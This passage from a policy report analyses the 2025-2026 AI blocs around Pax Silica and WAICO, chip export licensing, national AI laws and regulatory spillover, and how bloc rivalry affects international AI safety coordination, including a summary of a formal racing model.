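The other 130 of the UN's 193 members, about two thirds, have joined neither. If Singapore has joined WAICO, two countries are in both groups and 131 are in neither. The EU's participation in Pax Silica makes a bigger difference. Seven EU members take part individually, and counting the other 20 would reduce the number outside both groups to about 110, or 57% of the UN.

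These totals count Dominica the same as India, but the countries outside both groups are not all small. They include Saudi Arabia, Turkey, Egypt, Nigeria, Mexico and Thailand. Taiwan has not signed Pax Silica, although it makes most of the world's advanced AI chips and took part in the first summit. No African country has joined Pax Silica, and about 40 of the continent's 54 states belong to neither group.

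An overlap of one is still lower than chance would produce. If governments joined each group independently of the other, the expected number in both would be:

26 × 38 ÷ 193 ≈ 5

Two random lists of these lengths would share one country or none only about 2% of the time, so governments in one group do seem to stay out of the other. However, this comparison ignores the countries' existing ties and divisions, so it cannot show that AI divided them.

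Older alliances explain much of the American list. Nine of the 25 states besides the United States belong to NATO, and Japan, South Korea, Australia and the Philippines have long-standing defense treaties with Washington. No WAICO member belongs to NATO, but Brazil is a party to the Rio Treaty of 1947, a collective defense pact that includes the United States. The United States has also designated Brazil, Kenya and Pakistan as major non-NATO allies.

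Geography explains less, because neighbouring countries have joined different groups. In the Persian Gulf, the UAE and Qatar joined Pax Silica, while Oman was a founder of WAICO (Ameerudheen, 2026, *Oman signs agreement establishing global AI cooperation body*). Seven of the 11 members of the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN) have joined WAICO: Brunei, Cambodia, Indonesia, Laos, Malaysia, Myanmar and Vietnam. The Philippines and Singapore are in Pax Silica, and Thailand and Timor-Leste are not listed as members of either. Singapore's ministry said that ASEAN had no common position on either group.

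### Regime type and the chip rule

The two groups differ sharply in regime type. Freedom House, a US organization, rates countries as free, partly free or not free based on their political rights and civil liberties. The table uses its 2025 ratings and counts the 37 WAICO members whose names are known. Kazakhstan appears in both rows.

| Group | Free | Partly free | Not free |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pax Silica (26 states) | 18 | 5 | 3 |
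| WAICO (37 states) | 5 | 9 | 23 |

About 69% of Pax Silica's members are free, compared with 14% of WAICO's. The contrast is much clearer than in surveillance purchases, where even the less democratic governments bought most of their systems from companies outside China. Joining an organization takes little and may express political sympathy, while a purchase also has to meet a need and fit a budget.

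Regime type alone did not decide membership. Kazakhstan, Qatar and the UAE joined the American group despite being rated not free, and Brazil, South Africa, Senegal, Lesotho and Dominica joined the Chinese one despite being rated free. Income may explain part of the pattern. WAICO members are poorer on average, so they have more to gain from the training and wider access to technology it promises than a rich country like Norway does.

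The November 2026 chip rule only loosely matches the division into two groups. Of the five countries where exporters now need licenses because of diversion risk, Brazil, Indonesia and Malaysia belong to WAICO, Thailand belongs to neither group, and Singapore helped found Pax Silica. WAICO members make up three of the five, well above their 20% share of UN members, but five countries are too few to show that US officials were punishing membership. The officials' stated concern was diversion, and Singapore and Malaysia are both central to the Megaspeed investigation.

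The rule's license requirement applied to Singapore's companies even though Singapore was a founding member and had also signed a declaration on safeguarding sensitive technology. The Commerce Department released the rule on November 16, the same day newspapers reported that Singapore had signed the declaration.

### The United Arab Emirates

The UAE's experience shows that access to American chips can require cutting ties with Chinese technology companies. The country's leading AI company, G42, once used Huawei equipment and owned shares in Chinese technology companies. In December 2023, its chief executive told the Financial Times that it was phasing out Chinese hardware because it could not work with both the US and China. Its investment arm sold its Chinese holdings soon afterward. In April 2024, Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in G42 and took a seat on its board, under a security agreement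 that the US and UAE governments supported.

The two countries announced a larger deal in May 2025, when President Trump visited Abu Dhabi. It included a data center campus with a planned capacity of five gigawatts. The UAE promised to build or finance data centers in the United States at least as large and powerful as its own, and to bring its national security rules closer to American ones, with protections against diversion. Reuters reported a preliminary understanding that would let the country import up to 500,000 of Nvidia's best chips a year. A fifth would go to G42 and the rest to American companies operating there.

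Most of that computing power would therefore be in the UAE but under American management. The licenses also came slowly. The November 2025 approval of up to 35,000 chips for G42 covered about a third of its annual share under the reported plan.

The UAE joined Pax Silica in January 2026, two months after that approval, so membership was not a condition of its first large shipment. Saudi Arabia received an identical approval in November 2025 and has not joined either group, which supports the same conclusion. In July 2026, MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East reported that the US had further relaxed chip curbs for the UAE after its support in the Iran conflict. If that support was the reason, the UAE gained the further relaxation through military cooperation, not by joining Pax Silica.

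G42's break with Chinese hardware is the clearest known case of a choice between the two sides, but it did not extend to every layer of the AI stack. In September 2025, G42 and an Abu Dhabi university released a reasoning model called K2 Think. They built its first version on Qwen, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba. The UAE's mobile operators also continued to work with Huawei on their 5G networks. The United States gained control over where its chips go and who manages them, which is narrower than a general break with Chinese technology and was probably easier for the UAE to accept.

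### Kazakhstan

Kazakhstan signed the Pax Silica Declaration in June 2026 and the WAICO agreement three weeks later. Joining both fits what its government calls a multi-vector foreign policy, which means keeping practical relations with competing powers without aligning exclusively with any of them. Kazakhstan borders both Russia and China, so a complete break with either is unlikely.

Kazakhstan has little to offer in chips or advanced models but a great deal in energy and minerals. According to The Times of Central Asia, it mined about 40% of the world's uranium in 2025 and was the source of 28% of the uranium delivered to American civilian reactors, second only to Canada. It also processes nuclear fuel and several metals used in electronics. A planned plant would produce 15 tonnes of gallium a year, with a long-term supply agreement with the Japanese company Mitsubishi. China has restricted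 gallium exports, so the plant would be useful to the other members of Pax Silica.

Washington has considered making countries choose. Reuters reported in August 2026 that the State Department had drafted a letter to the 35 signatories of the AI Opportunity Statement, warning that participation in Pax Silica could be incompatible with membership in competing initiatives. The draft was undated, and the department had not publicly adopted its position when The Times of Central Asia discussed it later that month. If adopted, the position would put pressure on Kazakhstan and make WAICO membership less attractive to Singapore.

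The pressure might vary by project. When asked in January 2026 about countries with close ties to China, Helberg distinguished between minerals and chip manufacturing, saying that different issues raised "different levels of sensitivity". A uranium contract can go ahead without giving China access to any American technology. A data center is more sensitive, and Kazakhstan also has a national supercomputer, launched in 2025, that uses Nvidia's H200 chips. The country has tightened its controls on dual-use trade and introduced electronic tracking of controlled goods, which may help it persuade Washington that the chips are safe there.

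Kazakhstan can hedge partly because both sides want what it sells. A country without uranium, rare metals or an important trade route would have less to bargain with if the State Department sent its letter.

### Malaysia

Malaysia belongs to WAICO, but much of its AI industry runs on American technology. The country ranks fourth in the world in net exports of AI-related hardware, behind Taiwan, South Korea and Thailand, according to IMF figures that Starr cites. Microsoft and Google announced investments of about $2 billion each in Malaysian data centers and cloud services in 2024. ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, announced plans to invest about the same amount in an AI center there.

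The Malaysian government has tried to keep both American and Chinese investors. In May 2025 it withdrew its support for a plan to install Huawei's AI chips after the plan drew attention in Washington. That July it began requiring permits and 30 days' notice for exports and transshipments of advanced AI chips of American origin. A year later it signed the WAICO agreement, and four months after that the United States put Malaysia on the new license list.

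The evidence suggests that the United States put Malaysia on the list because of the chips in its data centers, some of which served Chinese customers. It was probably not punishing Malaysia for joining WAICO, since Singapore and Thailand ended up on the same list and neither was a known member. The United States saw Malaysia as a risk because it did so much business with both sides, regardless of what it had signed.

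The license rule now favors American cloud companies in Malaysia over local ones. If Malaysian companies cannot get enough chips, they might buy from Huawei once it has some to spare, which would move the country toward China, or rent computing power from Microsoft and Google, which would move it toward the United States.

India has taken a clearer position. It joined Pax Silica in February 2026, signed the San Francisco Declaration in November and has stayed out of WAICO. Deccan Chronicle's *India, US, Eight Other Nations Sign Declaration To Secure AI Supply Chains* (2026) places the declaration in the context of competition with China. The new country-based license requirement does not apply to India. But Indian researchers have been moving closer to Chinese researchers and away from American ones, which suggests that a country that has signed two agreements with one side may still not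 follow it in every kind of cooperation.

### Chips, clouds and models in use

Almost every country that has a choice still chooses American designs for the most advanced chips. Buyers in Malaysia and Kazakhstan use Nvidia's chips, as buyers in Japan do, because Chinese companies have few good chips to export. WAICO members therefore do not share a Chinese hardware supply, and some of the poorest have hardly any advanced chips at all.

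Cloud services are divided more evenly, though American companies lead. Researchers at the University of Oxford counted the world's publicly available AI computing hubs for a survey that The New York Times published in June 2025. American companies ran 87 of them, Chinese companies 39 and European companies six. Only 32 countries had such a hub, so companies in most countries have to rent AI computing power from abroad. The count treats large and small hubs alike and does not show how many customers each has.

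Countries come closest to forming two camps in their use of AI models. Microsoft estimated in January 2026 that DeepSeek had 89% of the market for AI assistants in China, 56% in Belarus, 49% in Cuba and 43% in Russia. Its share was much smaller in most of Europe and North America. Belarus, Cuba and Russia all joined WAICO six months later, so membership seems to match DeepSeek use.

But people in these countries had little choice. American companies do not offer their main AI services in Russia, Belarus or Cuba, largely because of sanctions and security policy. DeepSeek's popularity there shows what can happen when one side withholds its technology. In several African countries, where people could use the American services, DeepSeek's share was only about 10 to 20%. These shares are rough estimates that Microsoft, which competes with DeepSeek in AI services, inferred from incomplete data.

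Market shares for chatbots also leave out the open-weight models that companies run on their own computers. In November 2025, Singapore's national AI program released a version of its language model for Southeast Asia based on Qwen, a Chinese model family from Alibaba, after building earlier versions on American models. A month later, Singapore signed the Pax Silica Declaration. Singapore and the UAE, both in the inner group of ten, have used Qwen for prominent national projects.

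### The case for two blocs and the case for hedging

The first evidence for two blocs is that the groups share almost no members. No published rule forbade governments from joining both, but only Kazakhstan is known to have done so. The groups' members also differ in regime type and in their links to Washington, and the American group is developing an inner circle with its own working groups on technology protection. The draft letter suggests that some US officials want membership to be exclusive. Countries under heavy US sanctions already lack most American AI, and their people use Chinese services far more than people elsewhere do.

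Much of this evidence concerns declarations made in the past 12 months. About 130 states have joined neither group, and joining has so far required few changes in what a country buys. The small overlap between the groups may also exaggerate the divide, because a government that wants good relations with both powers can sign with one and trade with the other, as Malaysia and Singapore do.

Officials in the region describe their choices in these terms. MDDI told Singapore's parliament that looking at the overall relationship with each partner was more meaningful than comparing individual initiatives one to one, and mentioned a cyber dialogue with the United States and a digital policy dialogue with China. Singapore's conduct fits this claim, which suggests that it isn't concealing a choice it has already made. It was considering WAICO's invitation nine months after it helped found Pax Silica.

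The ten signatories of the San Francisco Declaration come closest to an AI bloc. They include the main designer of AI chips, two of the most important makers of chipmaking tools and memory, and several large investors. Yet the United States requires a license to send advanced chips to at least one of them, and two of the ten have built national models on Chinese ones. WAICO is less of a bloc. It has a treaty and a headquarters, but its members do not share a source of chips, and many use American cloud services and models. Russia, Belarus, Cuba and Iran are a partial exception, although American sanctions cut them off before WAICO existed.

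Most countries' behavior in 2025 and 2026 is therefore better described as hedging than as joining a camp, though some can hedge far more easily than others. Hedging is easiest with models, because anyone can download one and replace it later, and hardest with advanced chips, because the United States can refuse a license and China cannot yet offer a substitute. Countries would have less room to hedge if Washington made Pax Silica membership exclusive and tied it to chip licenses, and more if Huawei had enough competitive chips to export.

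## Do different AI laws lock countries into different technology?

A country can buy from both the United States and China only if suppliers from both can meet its laws at a reasonable cost. If only American products met one country's AI law and only Chinese products met its neighbor's, the two countries could end up using different technology even if neither had joined a bloc. But companies usually prefer to build one product rather than several, so they may follow the strictest large market's rules everywhere. A demanding law would then make products more alike.

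### One model in three markets

Suppose a company has trained a general-purpose model, one that can perform many tasks, and wants to offer it to the public as a chatbot. The table lists the company's main duties in December 2026. The American column relies mostly on California law, because the most detailed duties for developers in the United States come from the states.

| | European Union | United States | China |
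|---|---|---|---|
| Before release | Technical documents, a copyright policy and a public summary of the training data | A published safety framework and a report on each new frontier model (California) | A security assessment and registration with the internet regulator |
| Testing | Tests for severe risks, for the most powerful models only | The developer chooses its tests and publishes a summary | Tests against banks of questions, largely about prohibited content |
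| Content | Bans on a few uses, such as making sexual images of people without their consent | Few limits on lawful speech, but extra conditions for federal purchases | Answers must uphold "core socialist values" and must not undermine state power |
| Labeling | Machine-readable marks on AI-generated content | Hidden marks in images, video and audio from large providers (California) | Visible labels and hidden marks |
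| Penalties | Up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher | Up to $1 million per violation of the frontier model law (California) | Suspension of the service, and fines under data and cybersecurity laws |

The EU's AI Act presumes that a model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. The developer must then test the model, reduce the risks it finds, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026), the rules for general-purpose models began to apply in August 2025, but the EU could not fine their developers until a year later. Most large developers follow a voluntary Code of Practice that explains how to comply. Google signed it but warned that the Act and the code could slow AI development and deployment in Europe.

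California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act took effect in January 2026. It covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU threshold, and its main duties apply only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. A model trained with 5 × 10²⁵ operations would face the EU's strictest duties but none under the California law. A similar New York law is due to take effect in January 2027. These state laws may not last, because President Trump ordered the Justice Department in December 2025 to challenge state AI laws in court. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, argues for rules specific to each use and sector, MeriTalk reports.

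China regulates AI through separate measures on recommendation algorithms, synthetic media, chatbots and labeling. Its 2023 measures on generative AI require a security assessment for services that could influence public opinion, which covers most public chatbots. Technical guidance issued in February 2024 indicates what the assessment involves. The developer needs a bank of at least 2,000 questions, and at least 90% of the answers in a sample of 1,000 must be acceptable. The model must also refuse at least 95% of the questions it should refuse and no more than 5% of those it should answer. A general AI law has been under discussion for years, and in November 2026 China's economic planning agency said the country would speed up AI legislation and set safety standards for the whole life cycle of AI systems, according to ifeng's *China fits AI with a "safety valve"*.

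A developer can probably reuse much of its paperwork between California and the EU. Both require a written account of how it handles severe risks, and one set of tests can support both accounts. A company could write one safety report for California, the EU and China, but the Chinese rules also change what a model may tell its users, so the company would need a different chatbot there.

### The EU's new timetable

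The EU amended its AI Act in 2026 through a regulation called the Digital Omnibus on AI, which entered into force on July 27, according to the law firm Cooley. The main change delays the rules for high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, by 16 months, to December 2, 2027. The rules for AI built into regulated products, such as medical devices, will apply from August 2, 2028.

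The delay happened partly because companies had no technical standards to follow. A company that meets an official European standard is legally presumed to comply with the law. The European Parliament reports that the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025, and that by October 2026 they had published only one of the standards, on quality management. The Commission has not yet requested any standards for general-purpose models. The Code of Practice guides developers of these models, but following it does not give them the same legal presumption.

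The Omnibus also added a ban, in force since December 2, 2026, on AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or intimate images of people without their consent, according to the Slovenian regulator AKOS. The amendments also give the EU's AI Office a larger enforcement role, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). The legal scholar Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, calls the changes more cosmetic than real and argues that Brussels has only given itself more time. The delay affects developers of general-purpose models mainly through their customers. For example, a recruitment company that builds on such a model has longer to prepare.

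### The Declaration on AI Opportunity

In June 2026, US officials tried to win support for lighter AI rules with the AI Opportunity Statement, which they launched as the Declaration on AI Opportunity at the second Pax Silica summit in Washington. Jacob Helberg told the summit that governments should approach AI "through the lens of opportunity" instead of restriction, according to *US Launches Pax Silica AI Partnership for Tech Supply Chains* (IANS, 2026).

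The *Joint Statement on AI Opportunity Partnership*, published in full by Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, is much milder than the speech. The signatories support policies that "advance technological innovation and promote investment" and aim for a "pro-growth regulatory environment". They also plan joint research on supply chains, hope to encourage private investment, and will explore exporting "our AI stack" together. The statement does not mention China, set a limit on regulation or call for any law to be repealed. A government could sign it and still require safety tests, provided it considered the tests compatible with growth.

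A US official spoke of more than 20 backers on the first day, but the final count was 35 countries and regions, according to *Participation of Senior Deputy Minister AKAHORI in the second “Pax Silica Summit”* (2026) from Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs. They include Japan and India, as Deccan Chronicle's *India Among 35 Nations In US-Led Push For Trusted Ai Supply Chains* (2026) confirms. Middle East AI News' *Bahrain, Qatar and UAE sign Pax Silica Summit joint statement* names three more, including Bahrain, which had not joined Pax Silica.

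The same day, the European Commission signed the separate Pax Silica Declaration on the EU's behalf. The Commission's *Commission signs Pax Silica declaration* (2026) presents the signature as a contribution to Europe's "tech sovereignty". The Next Web's *The EU signs up to Pax Silica* calls the timing awkward, since the tech sovereignty agenda aims to reduce dependence on foreign suppliers, including American ones. The US ambassador to the EU welcomed the signature as part of a program that meant "more power to private industry" (Brussels Report, 2026).

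Joining Pax Silica does not seem to have changed European law. The Commission proposed the Omnibus in November 2025, a month before Pax Silica began, so the delay to the high-risk rules cannot have been a condition of membership. The EU then went ahead with its new bans. In September 2026 the Commission and leaders or ministers from 21 countries called for mandatory testing of the most advanced models before release (Stanciuc, 2026, *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*). Germany, the Netherlands, Finland, Australia and Singapore, which all take part in Pax Silica, backed the call. The United States, Britain, Japan and India did not sign, and neither did China. Pax Silica members therefore disagree about whether such testing should be mandatory.

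### Laws in five other countries

If laws followed the camps, Pax Silica members would regulate lightly and WAICO members would copy China. Five countries offer a small test.

South Korea, a founding member of Pax Silica, has a broad AI law that combines a European structure with an American threshold. The law, which took effect in January 2026, imposes extra duties on "high-impact" AI in fields such as health care and hiring, much as the EU does for high-risk systems. For the most powerful models, the government chose a threshold of 10²⁶ operations, the figure President Biden used in a 2023 executive order and California later adopted. The penalties are much weaker than European or American ones. The largest fine is 30 million won, about $20,000, and the government promised at least a year without fines.

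Japan fits the American preference better. Its 2025 law promotes AI research and use, lets the government investigate harmful practices and issue guidance, and imposes no fines. But Japan had favored voluntary guidelines for years before it joined Pax Silica, so membership did not cause this choice.

Vietnam, a WAICO member, passed an AI law in December 2025 that sorts systems into three risk levels and puts the heaviest duties on the highest. This resembles the EU's approach more than China's separate measures for particular technologies. Vietnam's data rules are closer to China's. Its 2018 cybersecurity law resembles China's 2017 law and lets the government require companies to store users' data in the country.

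Kazakhstan, which belongs to both groups, also regulates AI by level of risk. Its law, in force since January 2026, bans several practices that the EU prohibits or restricts, including undetectable manipulation and scoring citizens by their social behavior. Brazil is in WAICO too, but the AI bill its Senate approved in December 2024 follows the EU in banning some uses and regulating others as high-risk. The bill would go beyond the EU by making developers pay creators whose work they use for training. The EU's technology commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, planned to sign a cooperation agreement in São Paulo in June 2026 and called Brazil a trusted digital partner, according to Axios' *5 takeaways from Europe's tech chief on AI* (2026).

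All three WAICO members therefore have laws or bills closer to the European model than to the Chinese one. Similar wording does not prove copying, since lawmakers might independently decide to regulate dangerous uses more strictly. We can also learn little from it about enforcement, since an authoritarian government could adopt a European ban on social scoring and exempt its own police. But the laws do not follow the division between the two groups, and a developer that has prepared for the EU's rules will recognize many of the requirements in Vietnam, Kazakhstan and South Korea.

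### How rules could favor a supplier

A law can favor one supplier over another most directly through compliance costs. The European Commission estimates that compliance adds €23,850 to €40,400 to the cost of certain high-risk systems (Mills, 2026, *EU AI Act High-Risk Deadline Extended to 2027*). A supplier with 1,000 customers could cover the higher figure by charging each about €40, while one with ten customers would need €4,040 from each. Compliance therefore costs far more per customer for a new entrant than for an established company, whatever country either comes from.

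Data localization laws require companies to keep certain data within the country. Kazakhstan, for example, requires this for its citizens' personal data. A foreign cloud company must then build or rent a local data center, which gives an advantage to whichever company already has one, perhaps Microsoft in one country and Huawei in another. A hospital that stores its records in one company's local data center can't later move them to a cheaper rival abroad.

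Government procurement rules follow the rivalry more closely than general AI laws do. Australia barred DeepSeek's chatbot from government devices in 2025, and several South Korean ministries blocked it. In November 2025, Reuters reported that China had told new state-funded data centers to use only Chinese AI chips. A July 2025 US order requires federal agencies to buy only language models that are truthful and ideologically neutral. Such rules can also hurt domestic companies. According to Fudan University, the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company refused contract terms allowing any lawful use of its models.

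Technical standards set out how a product should work. In December 2019 the Financial Times reported that ZTE, Dahua and China Telecom were among the Chinese companies proposing standards for facial recognition and video monitoring at the International Telecommunication Union. The union's standards are voluntary, but the newspaper said governments in Africa, the Middle East and Asia often adopt them as policy because they lack the staff to write their own. World Trade Organization rules also generally require members to base technical regulations on relevant international standards. A company that has designed a standard around its own product can comply sooner than its rivals, and may hold patents that they need to license.

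American standards can have the same effect. The Emirati company G42 has proposed a system for tracking the location and use of American chips. The system builds on US cybersecurity standards, and G42 has offered it as a model for other Pax Silica countries, Middle East AI News reports. If a data center designed around this system used Huawei's chips instead, the system would be of little use.

A standard can also make switching easier. If every camera produced video in the same documented format, a city could replace its supplier without converting its archive. The effect of the Chinese proposals therefore depends on whether competitors can use the resulting standards freely, which may be possible even when a Chinese company wrote the proposal.

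### A worked switching decision

A law can make it unprofitable to switch AI suppliers. In an invented example, a city uses one company's AI system, and a rival offers an equally good one that would save 10 units of money a year for five years, or 50 in total. Moving the data and retraining staff would cost 35, which leaves a gain of 15. But the law would also require new compliance work for the rival's system, which the current supplier has already done for its own. That work would cost 20, so the city would lose 5 by switching.

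saving = 5 × 10 = 50

cost of switching = 35 + 20 = 55

The city would lose 5 by switching, so it refuses. Without the compliance cost, it would gain 15 and accept. The law has therefore protected the current supplier without banning the rival. Any compliance cost above 15 would have the same result.

The result depends on the time period and the discount rate. Over six years the saving would be 60, and the city would switch. If the city discounted future savings by 5% a year, the five years of savings would be worth about 43 today, and it would lose about 12 by switching. Migration is the larger cost in either case, so a government that wanted to remain able to switch might gain more from requiring suppliers to hand over data in a usable format than from weakening its AI law.

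The compliance cost also counts only if switching causes it. If a new law required the same work from both suppliers, the city would pay 20 whichever it used, so the 20 would not affect its choice and it would switch. If the rival had already done the work for another market with similar rules, or could divide the cost among ten cities, each city might pay only 2 and gain 13 by switching. Strict rules are therefore less of a barrier to switching when many countries share them.

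### The Brussels effect

The legal scholar Anu Bradford coined the term "Brussels effect" in 2012 for the EU's power to set rules for companies beyond its borders. The EU market is so large that leaving it is expensive for companies. A company that stays must meet European rules there, and if making a second version for other countries costs more than it saves, the company sells the European version everywhere. Foreign governments may later copy the rules, partly because their own exporters already follow them.

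The effect of different AI laws depends on whether companies can sell different versions of a product in different markets. In *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence* (2022), Siegmann and Anderljung expected parts of the AI Act to spread beyond the EU, especially where separate versions would be expensive. Training a leading model is so expensive that developers seldom train a second version. If European rules lead them to test the model for dangerous abilities or remove unlicensed books from its training data, customers in Brazil receive the same model. Companies can, however, turn labels and content filters on or off according to the user's location.

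Chinese content rules can spread in a similar way when they shape a model's training. In 2025 the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation found that DeepSeek's models repeated inaccurate or misleading Chinese government narratives four times as often as the American models it tested. The center is part of the US Commerce Department, which also restricts chip sales to China, so it is not a neutral judge. Foreign companies can retrain open-weight models to remove such answers, and some have. China's generative AI measures do not apply to services that Chinese companies offer only abroad, so this influence is probably a by-product of building one model for use at home and overseas.

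The EU may have less influence over AI than it had over privacy. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) warns that a turn toward deregulation could damage the EU's legitimacy as a regulatory power. The delay to its high-risk rules also gives other governments less practical experience to draw on. The United States is also working against common rules. The White House's *U.S. Promotes AI Adoption, Sovereignty, and Exports at India AI Impact Summit* (2026) describes the U.S. delegation as rejecting global governance in favor of "real AI sovereignty". Nextgov's *US opposes global AI standards but sees value coordinating on 'real-world harms'* (2026) reports that the United States still discusses some issues with allies.

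### Evidence from privacy law

Most AI laws are too new for researchers to have measured their effects, so the best evidence comes from the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU privacy law that took effect in 2018. In *Regulatory Spillovers and Data Governance*, Peukert, Bechtold and colleagues (2022) followed more than 110,000 websites before and after the law began. Websites, including those the law did not cover, reduced their connections to outside technology companies such as advertising and analytics services. This supports the Brussels effect, the idea that EU rules shape behavior beyond their legal reach.

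The same study also found a form of lock-in, in which Google lost less business than its smaller competitors and so gained market share. *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Janssen, Kesler and colleagues, 2022) found that the law led about a third of the apps in Google's store to disappear and halved the arrival of new ones. A strict law can thus spread across borders while leaving buyers fewer suppliers to choose from, and in this case the main beneficiary of the European law was an American company.

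*The Missing "California Effect" in Data Privacy Law* (Frankenreiter, 2022) compared the privacy policies of hundreds of American online services and found less sign of a Brussels effect, since many of the services treated European and American users differently. The two results are compatible because the studies measured different things. A website may use the same software for all its visitors but offer only Europeans the right to delete their data. For AI, this suggests that rules about how a company builds a model will have more effect abroad than rights it can grant country by country.

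Governments have also copied European privacy law. In a 2023 survey, Greenleaf counted 162 countries with data privacy laws, many of which share features with the European ones. The count doesn't show how many governments would have passed such a law without Europe's example, and it includes countries in both AI groups. China's 2021 privacy law borrowed heavily from the GDPR but added strict controls on sending data abroad. A country can evidently borrow from European law and still keep its technology market separate.

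### Delayed products and trade costs

Several companies have launched AI products late in the EU. Google released its Bard chatbot there in July 2023, about four months after the United States and Britain. Apple brought its AI features to European iPhones in spring 2025, about five months late. Meta launched its AI assistant there in March 2025, roughly 18 months after the United States. In 2024, Meta also did not license some of its Llama 3.2 models to companies based in the EU.

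These cases show a drawback of regulatory divergence, but the AI Act was not the main cause. The disputes over Bard and Meta's assistant concerned privacy law, and Apple blamed the Digital Markets Act, a competition law. The companies also have reason to blame regulation when a product is not ready or when they want to pressure lawmakers. In June 2026 Apple had still not released a new AI version of Siri in the EU. According to Axios, Virkkunen told reporters that "nothing" in the Digital Markets Act prevented the release and that Apple had made its own decision.

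The delays did not clearly push Europe toward China either. Italy's privacy regulator temporarily stopped ChatGPT from operating in the country in 2023 and ordered a block on DeepSeek in January 2025. A strict law that applies to American and Chinese companies alike may leave users with fewer products, but it does not make them choose one country's products over the other's.

Trade studies associate differences between regulations with less trade, even when no law bans a foreign product. Nordås (2016), an OECD study of services trade, estimated that reducing the difference between two countries' regulations by 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1 was associated with 2.5% more services exports, at an average level of trade restrictions. The estimate covers services in general, not AI specifically. ITIF estimated in 2021 that a one-point rise in its index of data restrictions reduced a country's trade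 output by 7% over five years. Either effect could make it harder for a buyer to change suppliers, but neither study examined whether buyers switched between American and Chinese companies.

China is the clearest case of law helping create a separate technology market. Under the February 2024 guidance, companies that built public services on another company's model were instructed to use one registered with the authorities. When Apple wanted to offer AI features on iPhones in China, it could not simply use ChatGPT as it did elsewhere, and Alibaba confirmed in February 2025 that Apple had chosen it as a partner. American companies' own restrictions, such as OpenAI's decision not to offer its services in China, also keep Chinese users on Chinese models. No other large market has a comparable combination of registration, political content rules and withdrawal by foreign suppliers. In Vietnam,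 Kazakhstan and Brazil, an American or Chinese supplier can still adapt its product and compete.

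## Why might blocs make safety agreements harder, or easier?

Safety coordination means joint action by states to reduce severe AI risks, for example by reporting incidents, sharing tests or agreeing on limits. A model that helps terrorists design a pathogen, or that escapes its developer's control, could harm people in every country, so even rival states have a reason to cooperate. Dividing into blocs could prevent them from cooperating, but it could also leave fewer governments to persuade.

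### Obstacles between rivals

Governments that compete over chips and markets tend to suspect each other's safety proposals. A Chinese official might see an American proposal to limit training as a way to preserve the American lead, while an American official might worry that Chinese inspectors would steal model weights. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* warns that competition over hardware, talent and military uses raises doubts about intent, access and verification in safety talks.

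Separation can also slow safety research. The Carnegie Endowment notes that technical research on frontier AI safety is well established in the United States but newer in China, and considers methods of testing for dangerous capabilities among the most valuable things the two could share. Because Chinese tests focus largely on prohibited content and European ones on severe risks, regulators in one market learn very little from a pass in the other.

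Separate hardware is a harder problem, because a government that checks a rival's data center needs a reason to trust the chips inside it. According to *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025), nobody can verify the whole structure of a finished advanced chip without destroying it. The United States would worry that Huawei had built in a way to falsify records, and China would have the same worry about Nvidia. Competing forums are a smaller obstacle. Neither Pax Silica nor WAICO includes both the United States and China, so a safety rule adopted in either forum would leave out at least one of them.

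Fear of falling behind affects domestic rules too. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) reports that American and Chinese lawmakers both appeared to back away from stricter proposals for this reason. When asked about pausing dangerous AI development, US Vice President Vance wondered whether China would pause as well (quoted in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, 2026). The Center for American Progress, a Washington think tank, argues that efforts to control AI are short of time rather than chips, energy or capital.

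### A model of the race

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, showed how competition could lead developers to neglect safety. In their model, n teams compete to build the first transformative AI. Each team has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so:

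score = c − s

The team with the highest score wins. Its AI works safely with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. A safe win is worth 1 to the winner and 1 − e to each loser, where e stands for enmity. A disaster is worth 0 to everyone. At e = 0, a team values a rival's safe win as much as its own, and at e = 1, it considers a rival's safe win as bad as a disaster.

Suppose no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. If all choose the same safety level, each has a 1/n chance of winning. A team that cuts its safety by a small amount ε raises that chance by ε/μ, and winning instead of losing is worth s × e. But it also makes its own AI more dangerous, at an expected cost of ε/n. Teams stop cutting when the gain equals the cost, which gives:

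risk of disaster = 1 − μ ÷ (e × n)

If μ is at least e × n, teams gain too little from cutting corners, so they all take full precautions. The table uses the paper's formulas with μ = 1.

| Teams and enmity | No team knows any capability | Each team knows only its own | Every team knows all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, e = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| Five teams, e = 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| Two teams, e = 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |

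More enmity raises the risk here, and so do more teams, unless μ is large and each team knows only its own capability. In that case only weak teams gamble, and a weak team is less likely to win against many others. The risk is also higher when teams know about capabilities than when they know nothing, because a team that knows it is weak, or that a rival is close behind, has more reason to take chances.

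Blocs could raise or lower the risk. In the first column, the risk depends on enmity multiplied by the number of teams, so merging five teams into two lowers it unless enmity rises to more than two and a half times its earlier level. But a bloc counts as one team only if its companies stop racing each other, and nothing in Pax Silica requires OpenAI and Google to do that.

The result about information seems to count against verification, but it comes from a model in which teams choose their precautions once and cannot react to each other. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can change speed at any time, and finds that secrecy makes restraint harder to sustain. In this second model, safety research advances at a fixed speed, and disaster becomes possible once the leading firm's AI gets ahead of it. If the risk of disaster is low, restraint cannot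 last. If it is high, restraint can last but all-out racing cannot. At intermediate levels, either can last, depending on what each firm expects of the other.

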